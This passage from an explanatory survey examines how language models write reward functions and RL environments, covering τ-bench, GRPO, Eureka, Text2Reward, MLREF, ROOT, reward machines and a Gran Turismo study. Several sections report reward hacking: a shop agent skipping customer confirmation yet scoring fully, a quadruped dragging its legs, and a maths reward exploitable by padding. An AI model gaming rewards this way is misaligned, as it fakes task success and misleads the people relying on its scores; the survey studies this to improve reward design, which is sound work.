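# Can language models automate reward modelling and environment construction? Zero-shot performance and the need for human supervision

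## What does reinforcement learning need, and which parts could a language model supply?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through this kind of training, called reinforcement fine-tuning, after they have learned to predict text. Besides the model, this training needs an environment to practise in and a way to score the attempts. People have mostly built both by hand, which is slow. Both consist largely of code and text, which language models can write, so researchers have been trying to use the models to build them.

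### A refund in a simulated shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as customer-service agents in a simulated online shop, where they might have to issue a refund. One of its tasks, slightly simplified, goes as follows.

The state of the shop is a database. One record is an order by a customer, Mei Davis, for a $54.04 water bottle and some other items, all delivered. The agent cannot read the database directly. Its actions are writing to the customer and calling tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that returns chosen items and refunds the money to a chosen card. A Python function behind each tool determines what the call changes. The agent also has a page of shop rules, one of which is that the customer must confirm a return before the agent makes it.

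A second language model plays Mei, following a written instruction: return the water bottle, money back to the credit card. Once the conversation ends, the grader compares the shop's database with the one that a correct refund would have left behind. If the two match, the score is 1, otherwise 0. (The original also requires the agent's messages to contain certain figures.)

In standard terms, the *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has read so far. Yao and colleagues also use "policy" for the shop's rules, which is a separate meaning. The *environment* consists of the shop's state, the permitted actions and what each action changes. A *task* is a starting state and an instruction, paired with a grader, so one shop can hold many tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives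 the formal version, in which a transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For the shop's tools that probability is always 0 or 1, while Mei's replies vary from run to run.

In everyday usage, "environment" has a looser meaning. Barber and Denain interviewed people in the environment industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2026. They note that some people use the word for a single software container with one task, and others use it for a collection of containers.

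A *grader* turns an attempt into a score. The shop's grader is a *verifier*, which checks the attempt against a fixed standard of correctness, here by running code. A *reward function* is code that computes a score from states and actions, often at every step. For the refund, it might give 0.2 for opening the right order, 0.3 for getting Mei's confirmation and 0.5 for the right final database. Robotics researchers rely on this partial credit because a robot hand that starts with random movements will almost never get a 1 if the score is all-or-nothing.

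Simple programs can't check some qualities, such as politeness. For these, developers can use a *reward model*, a trained or prompted model that scores or compares outputs. They may also write a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that a judge uses to mark the output, such as whether the agent named the item before returning it and whether it stated the amount. Some writers, including leehanchung in *The Training Grounds*, use "verifier" for all of these. The narrower sense, a program that checks outputs, seems worth keeping because anyone can read the program's code to find out why it made a mistake.

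As for who made all these parts, in τ-bench it was mostly people:

| Part | In the shop | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| State | 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders | People designed the layout; GPT-4 wrote code to fill it, and people fixed small bugs |
| Actions | 15 tools, 7 of which change the database | People |
| Shop rules | Conditions for returns, exchanges and so on | People |
| Customer | Replies to the agent | GPT-4, following instructions that people wrote |
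| Expected outcome | The database after a correct refund | People, sometimes by editing what an agent had done |

The laborious part was making sure that each instruction allowed only one correct outcome. If the instruction leaves out the credit card, the simulated Mei may ask for the refund to go to different places on different runs, and the grader will reject valid refunds. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task that the model seldom or never solved.

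Every row of the table is code or text, so a language model can at least produce a candidate for each. For the environment, a model can either write the shop as code or stand in for the shop by predicting what each tool call would return. Li and colleagues see reliability as the strength of code and almost unlimited variety as the strength of prediction. Someone or something still has to check whether each candidate is good, which is harder than producing it.

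### Learning from a group of attempts

A lone score is hard to interpret, since a 1 may only mean that the task was easy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets around this by having the policy attempt the same task several times and comparing the scores. With $G$ attempts, an attempt $i$ that scored $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

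and training makes the text of that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, less likely if it is negative.

Say the agent tries Mei's refund four times. Once it asks for confirmation and returns the bottle. Once it returns the bottle without asking. Once it returns the whole order, and once it apologises and does nothing. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. The agent that skipped the confirmation broke the shop's rules, but the database looks right, and Yao and colleagues concede that their grader can miss exactly this. So training pushes the policy towards not asking just as hard as towards asking. (When a policy comes to earn high scores without doing what the task was meant to require, researchers call it reward hacking.)

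If all four attempts had scored 1, or all four 0, every score would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The policy would then learn nothing from the scores, however different the attempts were. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts. A rare success, by contrast, gets a large advantage. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single success gets an advantage of about 7.9, against about −0.13 for each failure. If the grader accepted a wrong attempt, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as it would a real success.

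### Why environments became the bottleneck

Mathematics largely avoids these difficulties. The policy puts its final answer in a box, a program compares it with the correct one, and there is hardly any environment to build. Barber and Denain date the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar method, with one rule-based reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling training on verifiable rewards the new major stage in building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

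Laboratories ran into trouble when they wanted to extend reinforcement learning from maths problems, which need an answer key, to tasks such as processing refunds, which need a simulated shop. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites a product head at Scale AI, a training-data supplier, who said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (ChinaTalk, November 2026) gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks. The vendor may have to build a working clone of PowerPoint, then hire consultants and designers to write a rubric for judging the decks.

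GRPO also uses up tasks as the policy improves, because problems that the policy solves on every attempt stop contributing to training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes another training system, found that the number of these problems rose during training. The system discards every problem that the policy always or never solves and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps each training step useful but adds no new problems.

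Barber and Denain conclude that without enough good tasks, laboratories risk wasting much of the computing power they put into reinforcement learning. Some of their interviewees sell environments, which is probably a reason to trust this conclusion slightly less. But the arithmetic of the advantage supports it, and so does academic work. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes the availability, diversity and scalability of environments as a fundamental bottleneck for training agents.

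### Four degrees of supervision

When researchers report that a language model wrote a reward or built an environment "automatically", they can mean roughly four things, depending on what people supplied besides the description. The refund example can illustrate each.

- In a *single attempt*, the model reads a description of the task and the interface and writes, say, a grader for refunds. Nothing corrects it.
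- In *execution repair*, a program runs the code and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. If the grader looks for a column called "state" and the database has "status", this will catch it. It will not catch a grader that ignores the confirmation rule, because that code runs perfectly well.
- In *metric-guided search*, the model writes many candidate reward functions, a policy trains on each, and a fitness metric that people wrote ranks the trained policies. For the shop, the metric might be the share of 50 refunds, all with outcomes that people have checked, that a policy gets right. The best candidate goes back to the model for revision.
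- With *human feedback*, a person watches what the trained policy does and comments while the search is still going on: "it refunds people without asking them".

This ordering is imperfect, because a metric that ranks hundreds of candidates may well add more human knowledge to the result than two remarks from someone watching a video.

The best-known metric-guided search is the work of Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, who had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. They state the problem as finding the reward code $R$ that maximises

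$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that comes out of training on $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the fitness metric. $F$ is a required input, and in the experiments it came ready-made with the benchmarks. It picks the winner of each round, and its values also go into the written feedback from which GPT-4 revises the code. Each search ran for five rounds of 16 candidates, with five searches per environment, which makes 400 candidates. Ma and colleagues present the aim as automating trial and error "without human supervision". That is fair if it means that nobody stepped in during the search. It is misleading if it suggests that nobody had to define success.

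Later papers also use terms like "automated" loosely. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, call Eureka "fully autonomous", and their own system selects candidates using the benchmark's metric. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes its setting as fully automated but uses an evaluation score from the benchmark. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use the word even more loosely, writing of "only text-based instructions" for a system that includes human feedback.

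In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object to Eureka's approach, arguing that it cannot define for itself what good performance is. In their own system, a language model derives the metrics from the description. People contribute no more to such a search, however long it runs, than they do to execution repair.

The meaning of "zero-shot" also varies. Strictly, it means that the model works from a description of the task and the interface, with no worked examples or human correction. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for prompts without example reward code. Its pipeline still includes execution repair, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero, and the model starts from a compact summary of the environment that experts prepared. A separate mode adds human feedback. In *Causal Reward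 World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), "zero-shot" means that the model writes the reward for a new task in one pass, with no feedback on that task. Before that, the system learns from other tasks which reward components matter, using the fitness scores of policies trained under many different weightings.

Headline figures from different papers are hard to compare. Text2Reward (Xie et al.) reports results similar to or better than expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, or 76%, while Eureka (Ma et al.) reports beating expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. Text2Reward got its figure without searching against a metric, though some of its prompts included an example from another task. Eureka searched over candidate rewards and kept those that scored best on the same metric used in the final evaluation. The robots, tasks and criteria for success also differ, so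 we can conclude little from the seven-point gap.

A baseline's name in a results table can be misleading, because the version tested may differ from the original method. *RF-Agent* includes a comparison with REvolve, a method built around human feedback, but runs it with feedback from the environment instead. In the "Eureka-style" baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the agent first builds its own evaluator, then searches through two rounds of two candidates. This baseline uses GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than the original's GPT-4, but has a far smaller search and no ready-made metric. Its score could therefore be higher or lower than the original's for reasons unrelated to the method they share.

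## How well do language models write reward functions from a description?

On simple robot tasks, rewards written by GPT-4 in 2023 trained policies about as well as rewards written by experts. On harder tasks, a model's first attempt usually trains a poor policy, and much of the progress since 2023 has come from searching over many attempts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots and simple games, where researchers can test a reward by training a policy on it.

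### The reward generation problem

The task starts with an environment that has states $S$, actions $A$ and a transition function $P$ but no reward, and a goal stated in words, such as moving a cube to a marked spot. A language model reads the goal and a description of the environment, then writes a reward function $R(s,a)$. *Eureka* defines the best reward function as the one that maximises $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, the fitness of the policy trained with $R$.

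The metric scores the trained policy rather than the reward's code, so evaluating a reward requires training a policy on it. This took Xie and colleagues between half an hour and ten hours per task. A model that writes only one reward must therefore predict how training will go.

The formula uses $F$ in place of the goal stated in words. If the goal is a trot and $F$ measures only speed, the formula ranks a fast shuffle above a slow trot.

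### A reward for moving a cube

GPT-4 wrote the following reward for Xie and colleagues. A robot arm has to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal position. Condensed, with distances in metres, the code looks like this:

```python
def reward(gripper, cube, goal, holding, action):
    r = -0.3 * distance(gripper, cube)   # approach the cube
    r -= 0.5 * distance(cube, goal)      # bring it to the goal
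    r += 0.2 if holding else -0.2        # grip it
    r -= 0.01 * sum(action ** 2)         # avoid violent movements
    return r
```

The first line penalizes distance between the gripper and the cube, and the second penalizes distance between the cube and the goal. The third rewards a firm grip, and the fourth discourages large movements. The numbers in front are weights that set how much each line counts.

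If the gripper starts 30 cm from the cube and the cube starts 20 cm from the goal, the reward without its last term is −0.39 per time step. It rises to +0.10 once the robot grips the cube and to +0.20 once the cube reaches the goal. Reaching and gripping the cube therefore raises the reward by 0.49, while carrying it to the goal, which is the point of the task, raises it by only 0.10. A policy can still learn from this reward, but the incentive to carry the cube to the goal is weak.

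The experts' reward for the same task has stages. The robot gets up to 1 for being close to the cube and another 1 for gripping it. It gets up to 1 more for bringing the cube close to the goal, but only while holding it. When the cube is at the goal and the robot has stopped moving, the reward rises to 5, so finishing always gives a higher reward than hovering nearby.

Xie and colleagues tested how much the stages matter by removing every if-statement from the experts' rewards for six tasks, leaving plain sums of terms. These sums did about as well as GPT-4's zero-shot rewards on three short tasks and failed on three harder ones. GPT-4 also tended to write plain sums, even though the prompt recommended stages. It separated the stages more clearly when the prompt included an example reward from another task.

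The prompt also listed the usual components of such a reward, including the distance from gripper to object and a penalty on the robot's actions. To write the function above, GPT-4 therefore only had to match these components to the task's variables and choose the weights.

### Text2Reward and Eureka

Earlier in 2023, Language to Rewards had a language model assemble rewards from functions people had designed in advance. Text2Reward, which followed in September, let the model write free-form Python. On four of its 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards learned faster or succeeded more often than policies trained on rewards written by experts. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings to suit the experts' rewards, so if anything the comparison was unfair to GPT-4. But GPT-4's reward for opening a cabinet door did better partly because it left out the last stage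 of the experts' reward, steadying the door.

The researchers also tested six movements that had no expert reward, such as a back flip by a one-legged robot. They watched videos of the policies and judged that 94% to 100% of trials succeeded.

Eureka came out a month later and added metric-guided search. GPT-4 starts from the environment's source code, a short description of the task and general advice on writing rewards. Each reward function returns the total reward and the value of every component. After each round, a program lists how the best candidate's fitness score and reward components changed during training. GPT-4 receives this list and the best candidate's code before it writes the next batch.

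GPT-4 can use the component values to narrow down what went wrong. For example, if the grip term never changed during training, its weight may be too small, or the robot may never have got near the cube.

Across ten kinds of robot, Eureka's final rewards improved on the normalised score of the human-written ones by 52% on average. The first batch fell short of the human-written rewards on average, but later rounds overtook them. Ma and colleagues also tried writing 32 first drafts in one batch. This did worse than writing 16, looking at the results and writing 16 more, so the feedback helped more than extra first drafts did.

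### How good is a first draft?

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) measured the gap between first drafts and search more directly, on a harder version of the problem. In its system, LIMEN, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes both the reward and the observation function, the code that turns the simulator's raw state into the policy's input. People supply only a description and a success metric. The search tries 30 candidates, most of them revisions of earlier ones. For comparison, Jaswal and colleagues had the model write 30 independent first drafts per task and trained policies on all of them.

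| Task | First drafts, average success | Best candidate in the search | Same candidate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another in a grid world | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Reach several subgoals in order, across rooms | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Keep a four-legged robot in place while something pushes it | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Follow a moving target with a robot arm | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

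Even the best of the 30 first drafts fell far short of the search's result on every one of these tasks. The last column is a fairer measure of the search than the third, because picking the best of 30 noisy results favours lucky ones. The arm's success fell by 22 points when Jaswal and colleagues retrained with the same amount of training and more random seeds. (The grid-world policies did better partly because they trained for longer the second time.)

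They also searched over rewards alone, leaving the raw state as the policy's input. Success on the two grid-world tasks dropped to 19% and 1%, because the raw state didn't show how objects were related to one another and no reward could make up for that. But on the robot arm task, searching over rewards alone reached 70% success, against 45% for the joint search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search's observation functions had become too complicated. A low score in a reward-writing experiment can therefore come from the policy's input rather than the reward.

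First drafts were also weak when the policy was a language model. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Every run used three hand-written rewards, one for the right answer and two for the right format. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote ten additional rewards in each of five rounds. Each candidate was used to train Llama for 500 steps of GRPO, and the prompt for the next round included a ranking of all the candidates so far.

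Candidate rewards were ranked by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the given answers are right with how often the model gives a readable answer. The hand-written rewards alone scored 0.609. Adding one of Kimi K2's first-round rewards gave 0.596 on average, slightly worse than adding nothing. By the fifth round, the average had risen to 0.632. The best single reward reached 0.787, and a combination of five reached 0.795, which corresponds to solving 66% of the problems, compared with 44% for the hand-written rewards.

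The best single reward counts the lines in the model's reasoning and gives the full 3 points for three or more, without checking the answer. Ahmadi and colleagues found that the trained model typically wrote six lines, twice what it needed, and that its correct solutions were longer than its wrong ones, although the reward seems easy to exploit by padding. The hand-written reward for right answers presumably provided the rest of the training signal.

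I would trust the exact figures less than the direction. → 

Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 test questions that they used for the final results, so 0.795 is probably somewhat inflated, though selection alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.19. They also trained on five of Kimi K2's rewards drawn at random, and F1 fell to 0.047. They take this to show that the ranked feedback drives the gain. But the draw included a reward that had scored 0.059 on its own, so the drop may only show that one bad reward can ruin a sum of rewards.

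### Better searches

Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in each round, so a good term from one round can disappear in the next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, instead keep the terms in a permanent pool of modules and build each reward as a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, m_k(s,a)$$

Each module $m_k$ covers one aspect of the task, such as closeness to the cube. Between rounds, the language model can add, delete or rewrite modules. Each weight $w_k$ combines the language model's assessment of the module with how closely the module's reward tracked the policy's performance during training. If every candidate in a round does much worse than the best so far, the search goes back to the previous pool.

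Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, which uses tree search to find rewards, on 17 robot tasks. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained about 80 candidates per task. MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the better baseline on the seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, and 6.6% above it on the ten manipulation tasks. But Eureka had the highest mean on eight of the 17 tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's higher averages come largely from a few large wins, such as opening a cabinet, where it scored 0.997 against 0.701 for RF-Agent.

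The choice of language model made a bigger difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept only 41% of its performance on average across three tasks. On one of them, removing a bottle cap, the score fell from 0.987 to 0.041. Results from 2023 and 2024 models therefore probably understate what a current model would achieve with the same method.

These searches all maximise a number, but some goals are hard to express as one. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs, dragging the hind ones. It earns a high reward because it moves forward. In the paper's system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reward functions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the trained policies and describes what is wrong. The system stores every reward function with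 its results in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse.

A panel of three video models rated how well movements produced with ROOT and five baselines, including Eureka and Text2Reward, matched the request on seven tasks. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best baseline. People who compared videos for three of the tasks preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of cases, a modest lead.

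The panel's ratings are weaker evidence. The panel rated Language to Rewards highest of the baselines, but its trot scored only 9.8% on a simulator-computed measure of leg coordination, speed and smoothness, compared with 79.6% for Eureka's trot and 86.8% for ROOT's. The ablation is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the panel. On three difficult gaits, measured accuracy averaged 51% for the full system, 11% without the stored history and 2% without history or video.

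### Reward machines

The cube function depends only on the current time step. Some tasks have steps that must happen in order, such as finding a key, opening a door, finding a second key in the next room, and opening a second door. A *reward machine* tracks progress through such a task. It has a set of states $U$, one for each subgoal, and a set of events $\Sigma$, such as picking up the first key. A labelling function $\mathcal{L}: S \times A \to \Sigma$ detects events in the environment, and a transition function $\delta: U \times \Sigma \to U$ moves the machine to its next state. Each step forward can give a reward, which is added during training to any reward from the environment.

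Experts used to design reward machines by hand. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes them from a text description and an image, along with Python code for the labelling function and a sentence describing each subgoal. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct it. During training, the policy also receives a numerical encoding of the sentence describing the current subgoal.

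On three long grid-world puzzles, policies with a reward machine earned nearly the full reward, while an ordinary learner, a learner with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting directly all made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, a policy guided by the reward machine collected wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without it made almost no progress. The competing learners had no expert-written intermediate rewards, so the experiments show that GPT-4o's guidance is far better than none, but not how it compares with an expert's.

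Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had models of various sizes write reward machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks, and larger models got them right more often. Another language model judged correctness. It came from the same Qwen family as one of the strongest models tested, so the ranking may be slightly inaccurate.

### Where the rewards fail

The easiest failure to fix is code that doesn't run. Xie and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's zero-shot reward functions before any repair, and 87 ran. Of the rest, six misused an object's attribute, three referred to attributes that didn't exist, three had errors in syntax or array shape, and one imported the wrong package. All of these produce error messages, which is why execution repair fixed nearly all of them.

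Wrong weights are harder to spot because the code runs and each term looks sensible. Three of Kimi K2's 50 maths rewards brought F1 below 0.2. Ahmadi and colleagues trace this to heavy penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, so the model learned to avoid the penalties before it learned what earned a reward. When Liu and colleagues had the language model set the weights without evidence from training, average performance on three tasks dropped to 64% of the full system's. Models that score behaviour directly can also get the balance wrong. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* that small models favoured slow driving even when the prompt asked for speed.

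A reward can also leave out a side condition, or include it in a way that doesn't help the policy learn. In one of Xie and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. GPT-4's reward function gave 5 for a stable stack with the gripper open. But it gave about 3 per step for holding the cube in place, and only about 1 if letting go disturbed the cube, and the robot learned to stack the cube and keep hold of it. A person watched the video and pointed this out, and GPT-4 added a separate bonus for letting go. After two rounds of such feedback, success rose from zero to nearly 100% for rewards that started from a worked example, and by less for zero-shot ones.

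Sometimes the description itself omits a necessary condition. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it did so upside down, which the instruction had not ruled out.

Unfamiliar dynamics are probably the most serious problem, because the language model has to guess how the world responds to actions. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) studied this in intensive care, using hospital records on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. The policy learns from past treatments and can't experiment on patients. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max each wrote a reward function in a single pass, from a description of the task and a list of the available measurements. The paper calls the results "consistently suboptimal".

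Their own system, medR, gives the language model much more structure. The reward function rewards improvement in an overall health score, gives less weight to old measurements and subtracts a penalty for treatment. The model writes many versions of this function, and the system chooses among them using three measures computed from the records. The table shows the estimated value of the resulting policies, where higher (less negative) is better.

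| Source of the reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three hand-made rewards | −13.1 | −24.3 | −35.0 |
| GPT-5, single pass | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Qwen3-Max, single pass | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The single-pass rewards did worse than medR in every column but had mixed results against hand-made rewards. Both models' rewards did worse than the hand-made ones on sepsis, GPT-5's by a wide margin, and slightly better on ventilation. They also did worse on dialysis, but with only 857 patients, the confidence intervals overlap so much that the ranking is weak evidence of a real difference.

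The evaluation is also weak, because Xu and colleagues estimated each policy's value using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. They also measured how often each policy agreed with clinicians on patients who survived. For sepsis, the rates were nearly identical, at 27.6% with GPT-5's reward and 27.7% with medR using GPT-4. For dialysis doses, they were 54% and 66%, respectively.

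GPT-4 with medR's structure outscored the newer GPT-5 without it on all three conditions, which suggests that the structure supplied knowledge GPT-5 did not apply on its own. Some of that knowledge came from people. Xu and colleagues designed the three parts of the reward, and clinicians checked which measurements the model had chosen and why.

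## What happens when no person guides the search for a reward?

A search over reward functions trains many policies and must select one to build on. Most of the systems described so far selected it with a fitness metric written by people, and a few also had a person comment on what the best policy was doing wrong. A search without people needs a substitute for the metric and for any human comments. In a racing game, removing the human comments made the search much less reliable. On simulated robots, newer searches that use a model as the judge come fairly close to the results of searches that use the metric.

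### The fitness metric as hidden supervision

Even a fitness metric as short as "average forward speed", which is one line of code, guides the whole search, because the search uses it to score every candidate. If a person had instead watched and ranked all 400 of Eureka's candidates for a single environment, that would count as supervision.

Writing the metric can also require knowledge of the simulator's internals. Cardenoso and Caarls examined the version of Eureka released for IsaacLab, a robot simulator. For two of its robots, the metric uses an internal variable that doesn't appear in the observation code. Eureka gets its description of the environment from that code, so the prompt to the language model doesn't include the variable.

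Some goals, like sportsmanlike driving, have no metric that can be written down, or only an expensive one, such as a panel of expert judges.

### The Gran Turismo study

Ma and colleagues (a different Ma from Eureka's) worked with Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They compared their system with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over time. They gave their system a deliberately vague goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round of the search went as follows.

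1. GPT-4o read the goal and a commented list of the game's variables, then wrote ten candidate reward functions, each a weighted sum of components.
2. A filter kept five of them.
3. A policy trained on each of the five, for a fifth of the normal training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compared the policies in all ten possible pairs. It received video and driving data in 15-second clips and described the two cars' behaviour side by side. A language model then read the descriptions and named the better driver, with no ties allowed.
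5. A Bradley-Terry model turned the ten verdicts into a score $b_i$ for each policy.
6. A person watched the winner and wrote comments, which went into the next round's prompt along with the winner's reward code and training record.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that policy $i$ beats policy $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}$$

and finds the scores that best fit the verdicts. After four rounds, the final reward trained a policy for the full time. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search ten times, and did the same with two variants. One wrote a single candidate per round, so it needed no ranking, and kept the human comments. The other kept the ten candidates and replaced the comments with text from a language model.

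For evaluation, each final policy ran four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting in last place. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| | Ten candidates, human comments | One candidate, human comments | Ten candidates, model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained per search | 20 | 4 | 20 |
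| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

If human comments made no difference, a gap as wide as 10 against 3 would occur only about three times in a thousand. The gap between 8 and 3 is less certain, and 3 against 1 could easily be chance. Still, the single-candidate version produced its 8 valid agents from a fifth as many trained policies as the model-only version, and with very few comments. There were four rounds, so only comments made after each of the first three could affect the result.

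The model-only search sometimes worked. One of its agents placed better than GT Sophy, and its best distance to the leader was about the same as GT Sophy's 318 metres. But a user who ran it ten times would get seven agents that drove too roughly or left the track too often, and would need something like the study's human-chosen limits to find the other three.

### Why a good judge did not prevent drift

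Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of policies from the human-guided runs. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time, so its verdicts were not an obvious weak point. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The model's agreement was 71% when it had driving data but no video, and 63% when it had only video, although the people had also judged from video alone.

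Yet without human comments, the reward functions diverged in performance over the rounds. One possible reason is that the ranking is relative. Adding the same constant to every $b_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores only order the policies within a round. They don't measure whether any of the five is acceptable, or whether this round's winner is better than the last round's. If all five policies ram other cars, the least bad one still becomes the model for the next round.

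The replacement for the comments was also weaker than it needed to be. The language model had to summarise the agent's behaviour without judging whether it was good or bad, and the next round's prompt presented this summary as "ground truth" feedback. So the model-only version lost both the person and any statement of what to fix. The missing statement of what to fix probably matters most, because the single-candidate version had no ranking and still produced eight valid agents.

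The 74% may also overstate how well the judge did in the model-only runs. It comes from policies trained with a person's guidance, and agreement could be lower on the stranger behaviour of policies trained without it. The judge saw only the first lap or the first three minutes of a race that lasted 10 to 30 minutes, while the final evaluation counted collisions and time off the track over all four laps. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

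GPT-4o chose roughly the right components for a racing reward. All 200 reward functions used to train policies in the human-guided runs rewarded progress and discouraged collisions and leaving the track. They differed mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted only the weights, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of their best run. Adjusting the weights wasn't always enough, since one retuned reward produced an agent that placed better but collided more.

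Numerical optimisation is an obvious remedy for bad weights, but it still needs a fitness metric to maximise. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the components and Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials, to set the weights. Each trial trains a policy and scores it in simulation using that metric.

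The Gran Turismo results come from one game, one track and one car. The models tested are now old, and a current model might need human feedback less. One of the paper's authors gave all the human feedback and presumably knew how the study would measure sportsmanship, so an ordinary user's comments might help less.

### Checking a reward before training on it

The filter in step 2 used the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced to measure how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. It needs a set of recorded pairs of trajectories and a verdict on which of each pair is better. For each pair, a program computes the reward that the candidate function would give to both trajectories and checks whether the preferred one gets more. If the function agrees with $P$ of $n$ verdicts, the version in the Gran Turismo study is

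$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A function that agrees with 8 of 10 verdicts scores 0.6. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a version that allows for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of disagreements, $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by the person. Without ties, the two formulas give the same result.

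The check is attractive because it requires no training. But Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient predicted which reward would train the better policy comfortably above chance only after about 100 verdicts. Each of their searches collected ten verdicts per round, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last. They concede that the filter probably didn't help much.

In the Gran Turismo searches, the coefficient also measured agreement with the model's judgments, whereas the original coefficient measures agreement with human preferences. A reward function that reproduced the model's errors would therefore have scored well.

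Expert demonstrations can be used to judge reward code. *PROF* (2025) ranks reward code by how often it scores these demonstrations above other recorded behaviour and above noisy copies. This requires no metric or new training runs, but someone has to supply the demonstrations.

### When the model writes its own metrics

LEARN-Opt, a system by Cardenoso and Caarls, goes further and has a language model define success. People give the system a description of the robot and a one-sentence goal. The model writes eight reward functions. The system then trains a policy on each one and records what the policies do.

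The model then builds three "analysers". For each, it reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a numerical measure, and writes code that computes the measure and ranks the policies. Each analyser votes for a policy, and the majority wins. The analysers stay fixed for the five rounds of revision that follow, so this search, unlike the Gran Turismo one, at least has a constant standard.

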